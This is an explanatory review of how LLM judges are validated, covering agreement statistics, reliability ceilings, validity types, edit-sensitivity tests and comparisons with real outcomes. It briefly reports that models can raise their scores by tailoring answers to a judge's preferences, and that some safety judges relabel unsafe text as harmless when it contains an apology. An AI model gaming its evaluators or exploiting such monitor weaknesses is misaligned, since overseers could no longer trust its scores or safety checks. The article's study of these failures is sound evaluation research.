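# Human review and LLM-as-judge scoring in high-stakes evaluation

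## How LLM judges score, and what it means to validate one

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares texts against stated criteria. The texts usually come from another language model, but judges also score work by people, such as a student's exam answer or the transcript of a counselling session. In human review, a qualified person scores or checks either a sample or selected cases. Organisations combine the two because judges cost much less than qualified people. They then have to find out whether the judge's scores measure what they are meant to measure, and whether a judge that did well in one field will do well in another. Both questions matter most in high-stakes evaluation, where an error can seriously harm someone or lead to a wrong decision on something consequential, such as an exam grade, the clinical use of a chatbot or the release of a new model.

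### What a judge receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function that takes the item to evaluate, the criteria, the type of evaluation and, optionally, a reference such as a model answer. The judge returns a result, an explanation of that result and feedback for improving the item. A rubric is the written criteria and scale given to the judge or to a human rater.

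In pointwise evaluation, the judge sees one item and returns a score or a label, such as a mark from 1 to 5 or a pass. In pairwise evaluation, it sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. In listwise evaluation, it compares a whole set of answers. Results in one format cannot always be converted into another. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, and still prefer B when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer answer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z.

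Grading needs the pointwise format because a student's mark has to mean something on its own. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) is a typical case. The judge scores one student's solution against a rubric and a reference answer, and decides on partial credit for missing steps. *Judge's Verdict*, by Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), uses a simpler scheme. The judge compares an answer with a reference answer and returns 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial alignment or 4 for exact alignment. A second prompt shows the two texts in the opposite order, and the final score is the average of the two scores.

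### How the method spread

Before LLM judges, developers evaluated open-ended text by paying human raters or using formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference. The formulas work badly when many different answers are good. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues proposed using strong language models in place of human raters, whom they described as slow and costly. Their evidence made the practice credible.

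MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and mathematics. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4, then the strongest model available, compared the answers in pairs, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. On the first turn, GPT-4 and a human chose the same answer in 85% of the comparisons where both picked a winner, while two humans did so in 81%. Agreement between GPT-4 and humans was similar, at 87%, on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous systems and vote for the better answer.

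The best-known figure, 85% agreement, leaves out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, together about a third of the comparisons. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. The study measured agreement on which chatbot answer people preferred, so it is not evidence about exam marks or medical advice. Zheng and colleagues also noted that they had largely neglected safety.

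### Reliability, validity and domain

Reliability is how consistently repeated or parallel scorings give the same result. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended quality, for a stated use. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. If an examiner marks every script exactly two points too low, the marks are reliable but not valid for deciding who passes.

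Repeating a judge's scoring can establish only its reliability. Establishing validity requires an external criterion, a measure obtained independently of the judge, such as blind expert ratings, an official exam mark, a test result or a later outcome. In practice, most studies use human ratings and report how well the judge matches them. This assumes the human ratings are themselves sound, which is one reason agreement alone is weaker evidence of validity than it seems.

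A domain is the combination of subject, task, rubric, language and source of responses in which someone uses a judge. Transfer means that validity measured in one domain holds in a different one. Several things can change on the way:

- The subject. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by the share of correct answers they accept plus the share of incorrect answers they reject, minus one, so that 0 is worthless and 1 is perfect. The judge Gemma 4 31B reached 0.64 on mathematics answers from the small model Gemma 3 12B, and 0.18 on the same model's biology answers.
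- The task. Choosing the more helpful of two replies is different work from finding the faulty step in a proof.
- The rubric, including its scale. Chehbouni and colleagues traced the criterion "fluency" in SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored five summaries side by side from 1 to 5. Later studies of judges used the same ratings with other definitions of fluency, with scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or with pairs.
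- The language.
- The model or the people producing the responses. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge that managed 0.18 on Gemma's answers managed 0.53 on answers from another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B.
- The share of good answers, which can alter the results of a validation even when the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, since two raters who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

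κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 80% of 200 answers and agree on 85% of them.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Expert fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If the two gave their verdicts independently, both would pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with this expert on 80% of cases but have a kappa of zero. The table also shows that the judge passed 15 of the 40 answers the expert failed, which can't be worked out from the agreement rate or kappa alone.

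Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the share of good answers even when the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. If half the answers are good, its raw agreement with the truth is 80% and its kappa is 0.60. If 90% of the answers are good, raw agreement rises to 88% but kappa falls to about 0.47.

On a scale with more than two levels, plain kappa penalizes small and large disagreements equally. Weighted kappa increases the penalty with the distance between the scores. Quadratic weights, the usual choice, penalize a two-level disagreement four times as heavily as a one-level disagreement. Han and colleagues report a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.79 among their three human annotators, who scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1.

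Kappa makes the early claim easier to compare with later ones. Zheng and colleagues state that random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them. After the same correction for chance, 85% becomes about 0.70 and 66% about 0.49. In the preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five newer judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and found a median kappa of 0.22. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored highest at 0.30 and GPT-6 Luna lowest at 0.05. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.20 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.27, so the more capable of the two agreed less with the voters.

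Two features of the design lower these figures. The sample contains only comparisons where the voter picked a winner, so every tie from a judge (12% to 22% of verdicts) counts as a disagreement. Each comparison also has only one user's vote, and that user may have voted carelessly or had unusual taste. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that any strong model will reproduce human preferences case by case.

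Correlation instead measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, while rank correlations use only their order. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, and Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Han and Kim ranked nine systems, which makes 36 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each had a tau of 0.89, which means each reversed two pairs relative to the human ranking. Opus, at 0.67, reversed six, and Luna, at 0.17, reversed fifteen. The range was similar for English and non-English requests.

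Correlation with human scores cannot show whether a judge is uniformly harsh. Han and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with humans is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. Of the 54 judges they tested, mostly open models from 2024 and 2025, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus. Only 27 of those also agreed with the annotators about as well as, or more consistently than, the annotators agreed with one another.

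The usual measure of reliability for numerical ratings by several people is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from raters disagreeing about the same item. The measure has two common versions. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on brain-grounded models of meaning, describes the single-rater version as the correlation to expect between two individual raters, and the averaged version as the correlation to expect between the means of two separate groups of raters.

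### The reliability ceiling

Human ratings contain random error that no judge can predict, which limits how well even a perfect judge can correlate with them. The average human rating of an item can be modeled as a true value plus random error. The reliability of that average is the share of its variance that comes from the true values. A perfect judge would return the true values, and the correlation between those and the average ratings is the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, the best correlation to expect is 0.80.

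Averaging more raters lifts the ceiling, because independent errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of n raters from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the mean = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Raters averaged | One rater at 0.30: reliability | Ceiling | One rater at 0.50: reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
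| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Intraclass correlations near 0.50 are realistic for single human ratings of difficult material. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a study of LLM judges in qualitative research, reported values of 0.49 to 0.55, and only the averaged human ratings were reliable enough to use.

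A published correlation between an LLM judge and experts is hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the expert scores are. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, found correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. A correlation of 0.69 would be almost the highest possible against single experts with a reliability of 0.50, but well below the highest possible against an average of ten such experts.

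The ceiling is also easy to confuse with human performance. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses 80 raters' scores for second-language speech. One rater's fluency scores had a reliability of only 0.37, but the average of all 80 reached 0.98, which puts the ceiling at about 0.99. A single trained rater correlated with that average at about 0.62. A machine scorer that correlated with it at 0.75 would therefore beat the typical human rater but still be far below the ceiling.

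The rule is approximate. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes that in a finite sample a model's correlation can exceed the ceiling by luck. If the judge's scores vary from run to run, the ceiling drops, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) takes it as the square root of the product of the raters' and the judge's reliabilities. With a joint reliability of 0.83 for five raters and 0.90 for the judge, the ceiling is 0.87 instead of 0.91. Averaging removes only errors that differ between raters. A mistaken preference that all of them share stays in the average, and the formula treats it as part of the true score.

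### Ranking systems, estimating an average, deciding a case

What counts as good evidence depends on how the scores will be used. A developer choosing the best of several systems needs the judge to rank them correctly, and can tolerate many wrong verdicts on single answers as long as the errors do not favour particular systems. High rank correlations are common here, partly because the test is often easy. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, notes that a high correlation is easier to reach when the systems are numerous and varied, whereas practitioners usually compare a few strong systems or small variations of one.

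*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case from the same field, a baseline that kept an initial 256 human judgments and declared every remaining document irrelevant. Its agreement with the human labels was worse than chance, yet the resulting ranking of systems still correlated at 0.70 with the human ranking.

Errors that do favour particular systems are more serious, because collecting more verdicts will not remove them. Han and Kim found that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite rated their own provider's systems higher than voters did. They also found that, for eight of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Opus did not settle on the voters' choice at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Evidence for this use has to come from systems about as close together as the ones the developer wants to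 compare.

Estimating an average, such as the share of answers that are acceptable, requires scores that are at the right level as well as in the right order. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) imagine five summaries of legal cases written by an AI system and scored on a scale where 7 or higher means usable without edits. A worker who knows paralegal work scores them one point apart, from 5 for the weakest to 9 for the best. A judge puts them in the same order, also one point apart, but scores them from 1 to 5. The worker therefore accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

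One study compared 33 judge configurations, built on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini, with 4,501 ratings by people who reported experience in the relevant occupation. Every configuration ordered answers better than chance, but their estimates of the share of acceptable answers ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% in the workers' ratings. Even a judge with a nearly correct mean score could get this share wrong. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points too high on average on the nine-point scale, but its scores clustered around the threshold for acceptability, and its estimate of the acceptable share was 17.3 percentage points too high.

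For pass-or-fail verdicts Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the error arises. The share a judge passes consists of the good answers it accepts and the bad ones it wrongly lets through. With the judge from the kappa example, which accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, a system that is right half the time appears to be right 60% of the time, and a system that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time. Two systems 40 points apart look 24 points apart. The correction is

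true share = (share passed + rejection rate − 1) / (acceptance rate + rejection rate − 1)

which turns 60% back into 50%. Both rates have to come from cases with human labels, and they have to fit the answers under evaluation. When Fiedler corrected two models' biology results with error rates measured on only one of them, one comparison came out confidently in favour of the wrong model.

Deciding individual cases is the most demanding use of a judge, because errors don't average out. A judge can get the national pass rate right and still give a student the wrong grade. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how well a judge could choose the best of four answers to the same request. Over 5,000 requests, scores from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many teams would accept. Yet picking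 the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick.

Most of the overall correlation came from differences between requests, since some requests drew better answers from every system. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was 0.27, and two out of three comparisons ended in a tie. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61% on 7,000 matched pairs, though 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate the total. An examiner with only one script to mark can't use this method. Lyu and Thompson tested scores for single answers. Even after they adjusted the judges' scales to fit the workers' ratings, the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Only one worker rated each answer, so some of the unexplained variation was noise in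 the workers' ratings, but the amount can't be determined from their data.

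## Why agreement with human ratings is not enough

### The usual argument for replacing people

Researchers usually justify an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people on a sample of cases. They infer that it measures the same thing people do and can therefore score the remaining cases without them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, is a careful example. It uses GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1 for judgments that would otherwise need a scientist. Five domain experts relabelled a sample of the verdicts without seeing the judge's label or the name of the model under evaluation. Agreement between judges and experts fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts, which the paper presents as support for using the judges at scale.

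Other papers reach the same conclusion on less evidence. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark on appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Kappa was 0.452 on the one categorical question, and an estimate from 50 cases is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction. The paper still recommends automated scoring for large-scale judicial analysis. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge reached a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of human votes, while the human experts averaged 0.724 with each other. The paper divides the first figure by the second and describes the judge as reaching 67% of human agreement, enough for "a practical proxy". This ratio does not show the direction of the errors. The judge's false positive rate was 0.43, so it approved 43% of what people rejected.

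An LLM judge may agree closely with human ratings on a sample without measuring the intended quality. Concluding that it measures that quality assumes that the human ratings capture it, and that the judge agrees with them because of that quality and not something that happens to accompany it.

Applying results from the sample to the remaining cases assumes that those cases resemble the sample and that nobody changes the judge. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats a validation as specific to one combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. A team that validates a pass mark of 7 and later moves it to 8 has not validated the new mark. Developers also change the cases when they use a judge's scores to improve a system. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that a model can raise its scores by adapting its answers to a judge's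 preferences. The later answers then differ from the validated sample in the ways that most easily raise the judge's scores.

### Four kinds of validity

Chehbouni and colleagues list seven kinds of validity, drawn from earlier work on measurement. Four of them cover most of the ways that scores can agree with human ratings without measuring what they are meant to measure.

| Kind | What it requires of the scores |
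|---|---|
| Face validity | They look plausible |
| Convergent validity | They correlate with an existing measure of the same quality |
| Discriminant validity | They do not track some other quality instead |
| Content validity | They cover every relevant part of the quality |

Agreement with human ratings is evidence of convergent validity, and early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on it. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human ratings are a sound benchmark. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation, which found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently, or not at all, and often gave raters vague instructions. They also cite work showing that a judge's correlation with human ratings can be artificially high when the raters are very unsure.

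LLM judges do best on face validity because they can explain every score in fluent prose. Asking for an explanation can also bring a judge's scores closer to human ones. But the studies Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed either did not evaluate the explanations or checked only whether they were coherent and stable, not whether they reflected how the judge had reached its score. A reviewer may well accept a wrong score if the explanation is convincing.

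The evidence on discriminant validity is worse, as judges often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Some safety judges, which label content as harmful or harmless, can change their label to "harmless" when an unsafe text includes an apology. A validation sample with few apologies would not reveal this.

Content validity suffers when a judge cannot do the task it is grading or ignores part of what matters. Hate speech poses another difficulty because people disagree partly over what counts as hate speech, and judges that agree closely with one another may leave out some of those views.

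The position paper by Chehbouni and colleagues contains no new measurements. It shows that agreement can mislead in these ways, but not how often it does.

An LLM judge can agree with an expert on almost every answer and still miss the most dangerous errors. Suppose an expert fails 200 of 1,000 answers, 20 of them because they recommend a dangerous dose. The judge passes all 20 but matches the expert on every other answer. Raw agreement is 98% and kappa is 0.94, higher than most pairs of human experts would achieve, but the judge is useless for deciding whether the system is safe to use.

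### The strictest form of the agreement standard

Judge's Verdict, the benchmark by Han and colleagues, sets a more demanding standard than most validation studies. A judge first needs a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three human annotators. Han and colleagues then calculate its kappa with each annotator, average the three values, and compare the result with the kappas among the annotators themselves:

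z = (judge's mean kappa with humans − mean kappa among humans) / standard deviation of kappa among humans

The human mean was 0.801. A judge counts as "human-like" if it scores within one standard deviation of that mean, and "super-consistent" if it scores more than one standard deviation above it. Of the 27 judges that passed both steps, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent: Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Bagel 34B, all open models from 2024 or 2025. GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5 passed the correlation test but failed the second test, with z-scores of −1.55 and −1.85.

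These z-scores are less exact than they look. Three annotators make only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. Han and colleagues also report that the human mean varied with the judge under test, although their formula uses only the human pairs, which are the same for every judge. GPT-4.1 had a positive z-score of 0.41 even though its kappa of 0.792 is below 0.801.

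Passing the test does show that the judge could replace one of the three annotators on these question-answering tasks without much effect on overall agreement. It doesn't show that the annotators were right, or that the judge makes its mistakes on the same kinds of answers as they do. Because the judge and the annotators all worked from a reference answer, the result is also little evidence of how the judge would perform on tasks where it has to work out for itself what a good answer would be. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or miss the subtleties that people disagree about.

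A standard based on human agreement also gets easier to meet as the humans agree less. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement on comprehensiveness was only 0.09 on alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and almost any LLM judge could match that. Three LLM judges agreed with one another much more, at 0.41, but their correlations with the average human score were between 0.16 and 0.33. Even a very good judge would correlate poorly with human ratings this noisy, so the study cannot show that the LLM judges were wrong. It does show that LLM judges can agree with one another even when humans barely agree.

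### Testing whether a verdict changes when it should

Developers often check whether a judge's scores stay the same when they run it twice or change the format of an answer. A poor judge can pass both checks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models from 2024 score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 92.3%. Their scores had correlations of 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average scores of nine human raters. The human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is unusually high for open-ended answers, so noise in their ratings can't explain the models' low correlations.

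Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose testing stability together with its opposite. They make small edits to a text and sort the edits by their effect on the correct verdict. Some edits should leave it unchanged, such as a switch to a more formal style when the criterion is accuracy. Others should change it, even if they alter only a word or two. The size of an edit is irrelevant, and the sorting depends on the criterion, since the same change of style should alter the verdict when the criterion is tone. Each judge then gets two scores:

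- S, the share of edits that should not change the verdict and do not
- R, the share of edits that should change the verdict and do

A judge that gives every text the same verdict scores S = 1, because irrelevant edits never change its verdict, and R = 0, because relevant edits don't either. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but each averages 0.5, which is why Chen and colleagues insist on reporting both scores.

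| | High R | Low R |
|---|---|---|
| High S | Valid: the verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays put | Insensitive: stable, but misses changes that matter |
| Low S | Unstable: may be changing its verdict indiscriminately | Invalid |

Neither S nor R limits the other. A developer could raise S to 1 by removing every known sensitivity to length, format and order, and still learn nothing about R. As defined, R also counts verdicts that change in the wrong direction, so it can overstate how well a judge performs.

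Chen and colleagues applied the test to one quality, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. One example is the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Extending the claim to all basins changes its scope. Dropping "may" or adding "substantially" changes its strength, because the claim covers the same situations with more certainty.

One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that the facts were unchanged and that only the intended feature differed. Three people then compared the original and edited sentences without knowing which was which, and marked any that claimed more than the evidence supported. The judges were models from other families. The human step was essential because requiring a model to confirm that an edit made the claim broader would have limited the test to edits that a model could already detect. An earlier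 version of the procedure had this requirement, and in one check the model rejected all 12 strength edits. Each time, its response described the change but classed it as unimportant.

The three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences, and any two of them agreed on about 85%. Chen and colleagues kept 246 edits that should change a judge's verdict and 96 that should not. They measured how often each judge kept its verdict when it should (S) and changed it when it should (R). They asked each judge for a grade instead of a yes or no, then set the cut-off so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90. The seven judges averaged an S of 0.945 but an R of only 0.319, so they missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdict.

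| Judge | S | R | R, scope | R, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

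All seven judges detected changes of scope more often than changes of strength, with average detection rates of 0.383 and 0.262, although the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. Judges caught 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". However, they caught one kind of strength edit, removing the conditions under which researchers had observed an effect, 37.9% of the time, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. Chen and colleagues report that a different grouping they tried afterwards explained the differences between edits somewhat better.

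Chen and colleagues tested only one quality, which is the study's main limit. A judge that overlooks a missing "may" could still be good at spotting an error in a proof. They state that they covered four domains but give no results for each, so the study doesn't show how the scores vary between fields. The judges were all small or low-cost models, most of them from 2025, and the largest models available in late 2026 might do better. S may also be too favourable. The annotators could not agree on whether two kinds of edit that lengthen a sentence had changed its meaning, so Chen and colleagues excluded both, and length is one of the features best known to sway judges. Their abstract describes how scope and strength respond when a writer is told to be accurate, but in the body of the paper they list that experiment as not yet run.

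### Human labels that surface features can predict

If judges miss so many relevant changes, validation studies should have shown it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the labelled answers in those studies are too easy. They tested whether simple predictors, trained on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, could guess which of two answers the label favoured. The predictors were not given the question or any supporting evidence. Random guessing would be right half the time.

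| Collection | Pairs | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% |

The paper says this range of 55% to 67% covers five public collections, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains no pairs and has no comparable figure. GPT-4 agreed with human voters 85% of the time on MT-Bench, one of these collections. The comparisons behind the two figures are not identical, but a predictor with no understanding appears to get about halfway from guessing to GPT-4's rate of agreement with human voters.

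Controlling for length can introduce a bias towards shorter answers. RewardBench required the better answer in each pair to be no longer than the worse one, to stop judges from scoring well by favouring long answers. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of the pairs. RM-Bench presents its answers in three deliberately different styles, and its labels were the hardest to predict.

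The problem is most severe when labels come from how the text was produced, as when a developer uses one prompt to generate good answers and another to generate bad ones, then labels each answer by its prompt. On one such collection, built by a group that includes some of Chen and colleagues, the surface predictor was right on 99.6% of pairs. Agreement with those labels is therefore no evidence that a judge can assess the quality in question.

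The figures for the public collections should be read more cautiously, because short strings of characters carry some meaning and so gave the predictors some access to content. Good answers may also differ from bad ones in length or layout. Chen and colleagues had expected human votes to be harder to predict than labels that depend on how someone built the pair, yet MT-Bench's votes were the easiest to predict. They cannot tell whether their explanation for predictable labels is incomplete or whether people choose between answers to such questions largely by length. In either case, a judge's agreement figure is more informative alongside the surface predictor's score. If the predictor agrees with people 67% of the time, a judge's 70% agreement is weak evidence that it judges well.

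### More independent criteria

An LLM judge and a human rater can make the same mistake, such as taking a confident tone for competence. An external criterion guards against this only if the same mistake cannot affect it. The table lists four kinds of criteria, from least to most independent.

| Criterion | Why it is independent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blind expert scores | The experts do not see the judge's score or the source of the text | They read the same text and may be swayed by the same features |
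| Official marks | Examiners award them under their own rules, for a purpose other than validating a judge | They are still opinions about a text |
| Executed tests | A program passes or fails whatever anyone thinks of it | The tests may be incomplete or too strict |
| Later outcomes | They happen in the world after the scoring | They depend on many things besides the quality of the text |

Blind scores are more useful when they come from the people who will use the result. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) had real users assess research reports tailored to their own work. Four LLM judges, given the same context and six examples, predicted which parts the users liked, but none did significantly better than always giving the more common answer. This test still compares the judges with human ratings, but only those users could say whether the reports met their needs.

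*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared GPT-4o's marks with those of an official examining committee. Both marked papers that several language models had written for the exam that qualifies people for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave every paper a higher mark than the committee did and barely separated the good papers from the poor ones. It gave Claude's paper 90 points and the much weaker paper by the Polish model Bielik 85. GPT-4o and the committee gave similar marks for style and language, but their marks were far apart on the law, where GPT-4o overlooked many weaknesses that the committee had listed. This is a failure of discriminant validity, although the evidence comes from a handful of papers and one older judge.

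In programming, researchers can check a judge's verdict by running the code rather than relying on another opinion. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), every judge underestimated how often human-written code was correct, while code written by language models received more favourable verdicts. One explanation is that human code looks less familiar to a model. Other results are mixed. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarises earlier work in which smaller or open models often accepted incorrect code, while *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which a model predicted with high accuracy whether a patch would pass unseen tests.

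Tests can be wrong too. The first of these studies found a few programs that the judge had correctly marked wrong even though they passed their tests. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the judge rejected 219 of the 504 patches that passed the test reproducing the original bug, for reasons such as missing the bug's root cause or introducing a new problem. Some of these rejections were errors. In five cases, the judge mentioned compilation errors in patches that had already passed. Tests can also be too strict. The adjudicator in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) has access to the software maintainers' own solution and is instructed to flag tests that require details the bug report never specified, such as the exact wording of an error message.

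### Judge scores against real outcomes

Few studies compare a judge's scores with later outcomes. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, did so using A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which one leads to more purchases or sign-ups. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the winners of 330 past tests from screenshots of both versions. Its kappa with the real results was 0.141 (uncertainty interval 0.03 to 0.25). On the 150 tests with a statistically significant winner, kappa was 0.108, and the interval included zero. A more expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better.

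The new version of the page had won 76% of the tests in this collection, so a judge that always chose it would be right 76% of the time without any ability to predict the winner. In a follow-up on tests the judge had not seen before, Dooskin looked at the 33 cases where all of the judge's repeated votes agreed. The judge was right in 75.8% of them, but always choosing the new version would have been right in 93.9%. An earlier run had also produced unanimous verdicts on 31 of these cases, and the two runs gave the same verdict on all 31.

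Judges that used different models or prompts agreed closely with one another (kappas of 0.74 to 0.88) but much less with the real results (about 0.2). Fifteen human experts agreed moderately well with one another (a kappa of 0.53) but predicted the outcomes no better than chance. If Dooskin had validated the judge by its agreement with these experts, as is usual, a perfect score would have gone to a judge that could not predict winners. He suggests that models and experts have absorbed the same conventional wisdom about web design. The judge did agree somewhat more with the winners recorded for inconclusive tests, which that wisdom may have influenced, but the difference is too small to confirm his explanation.

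Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells this kind of prediction, and the data are private, but the company fixed its main hypotheses in advance and published results that hurt its own product. A more serious limitation is that these outcomes may be impossible to predict from screenshots. A judge that predicts sales poorly may still judge design well, but its scores can't be used to forecast sales.

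Education offers a closer parallel to high-stakes use, because tutoring should lead to learning, which a test can measure. In *EducationQ* (2025), GPT-4o scored 296 teaching dialogues from 1 to 10 on several aspects of teaching. Half came from cases where the student's test result improved. A statistical model based on GPT-4o's scores identified these cases with 77% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, which is some evidence that the scores tracked learning.

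It is weak evidence for classrooms, however, because the students were language models. The scores that predicted improvement also differed by teacher. They were the scores for questioning when Llama 3.1 70B taught and for feedback when Gemini 1.5 Pro taught. One estimate implied that a single extra point for feedback multiplied the odds of improvement by more than 5,000, which suggests the estimate is unstable. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that high scores for teaching quality are not enough to show that students learn. It also treats a test straight after the lesson, a delayed test and a test on new material as evidence for different claims, so even an outcome measure has to match its intended use.

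### When ratings are the only criterion

Defenders of agreement studies can reply that most tasks have no test or measurable outcome to check a judge against. No program can check whether a letter to a bereaved family is tactful. The opinion of suitable people comes close to defining a quality like tact, so a judge that disagrees with them is wrong. When there is an outcome, it may arrive years too late or only after someone has been harmed.

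When there is good reason to trust the human ratings, a judge that disagrees with them well beyond what noise would explain can be rejected without further testing. Agreement is therefore necessary in these cases, but it isn't sufficient, because a judge can reach the same level of agreement by relying on length or tone, or by getting the common cases right and the dangerous ones wrong. When the ratings are poor, disagreement may count in the judge's favour, as it did for the programs that had wrongly passed their tests.

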